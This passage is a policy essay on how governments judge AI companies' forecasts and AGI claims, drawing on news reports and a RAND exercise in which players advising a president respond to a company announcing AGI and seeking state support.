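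In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* said that AI companies' grand policy proposals would probably fail. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company was concentrating on the states, where it had a better chance. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Congress may still believe the companies, since it has also failed for years to agree on laws for privacy and social media, where nobody doubts that the products exist.

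If the illustrative numbers are roughly right, officials who ignored the companies' forecasts made only a small mistake, staying at 10% when they should have moved to 14%. It would be a larger mistake to be just as suspicious of claims that someone can check. The administration eventually avoided that mistake with Mythos.

### RAND's exercise

The hardest case would be a company that says it has already built AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that simulates this case, with participants playing the president's advisers. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

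The participants had to judge two unproven timelines, one from a rival state and one from a company that wanted help. They discussed whether the technical claims were true and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. They also debated what was holding AI companies back, and often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules. Some suggested giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

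If a government gives companies something valuable in response to a claim of AGI, every company has a reason to make the claim early and to choose a threshold it has already crossed. The participants' own definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had.

People who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted the most aggressive response. Predd and colleagues note that carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes, in which someone would usually ask to see the evidence.
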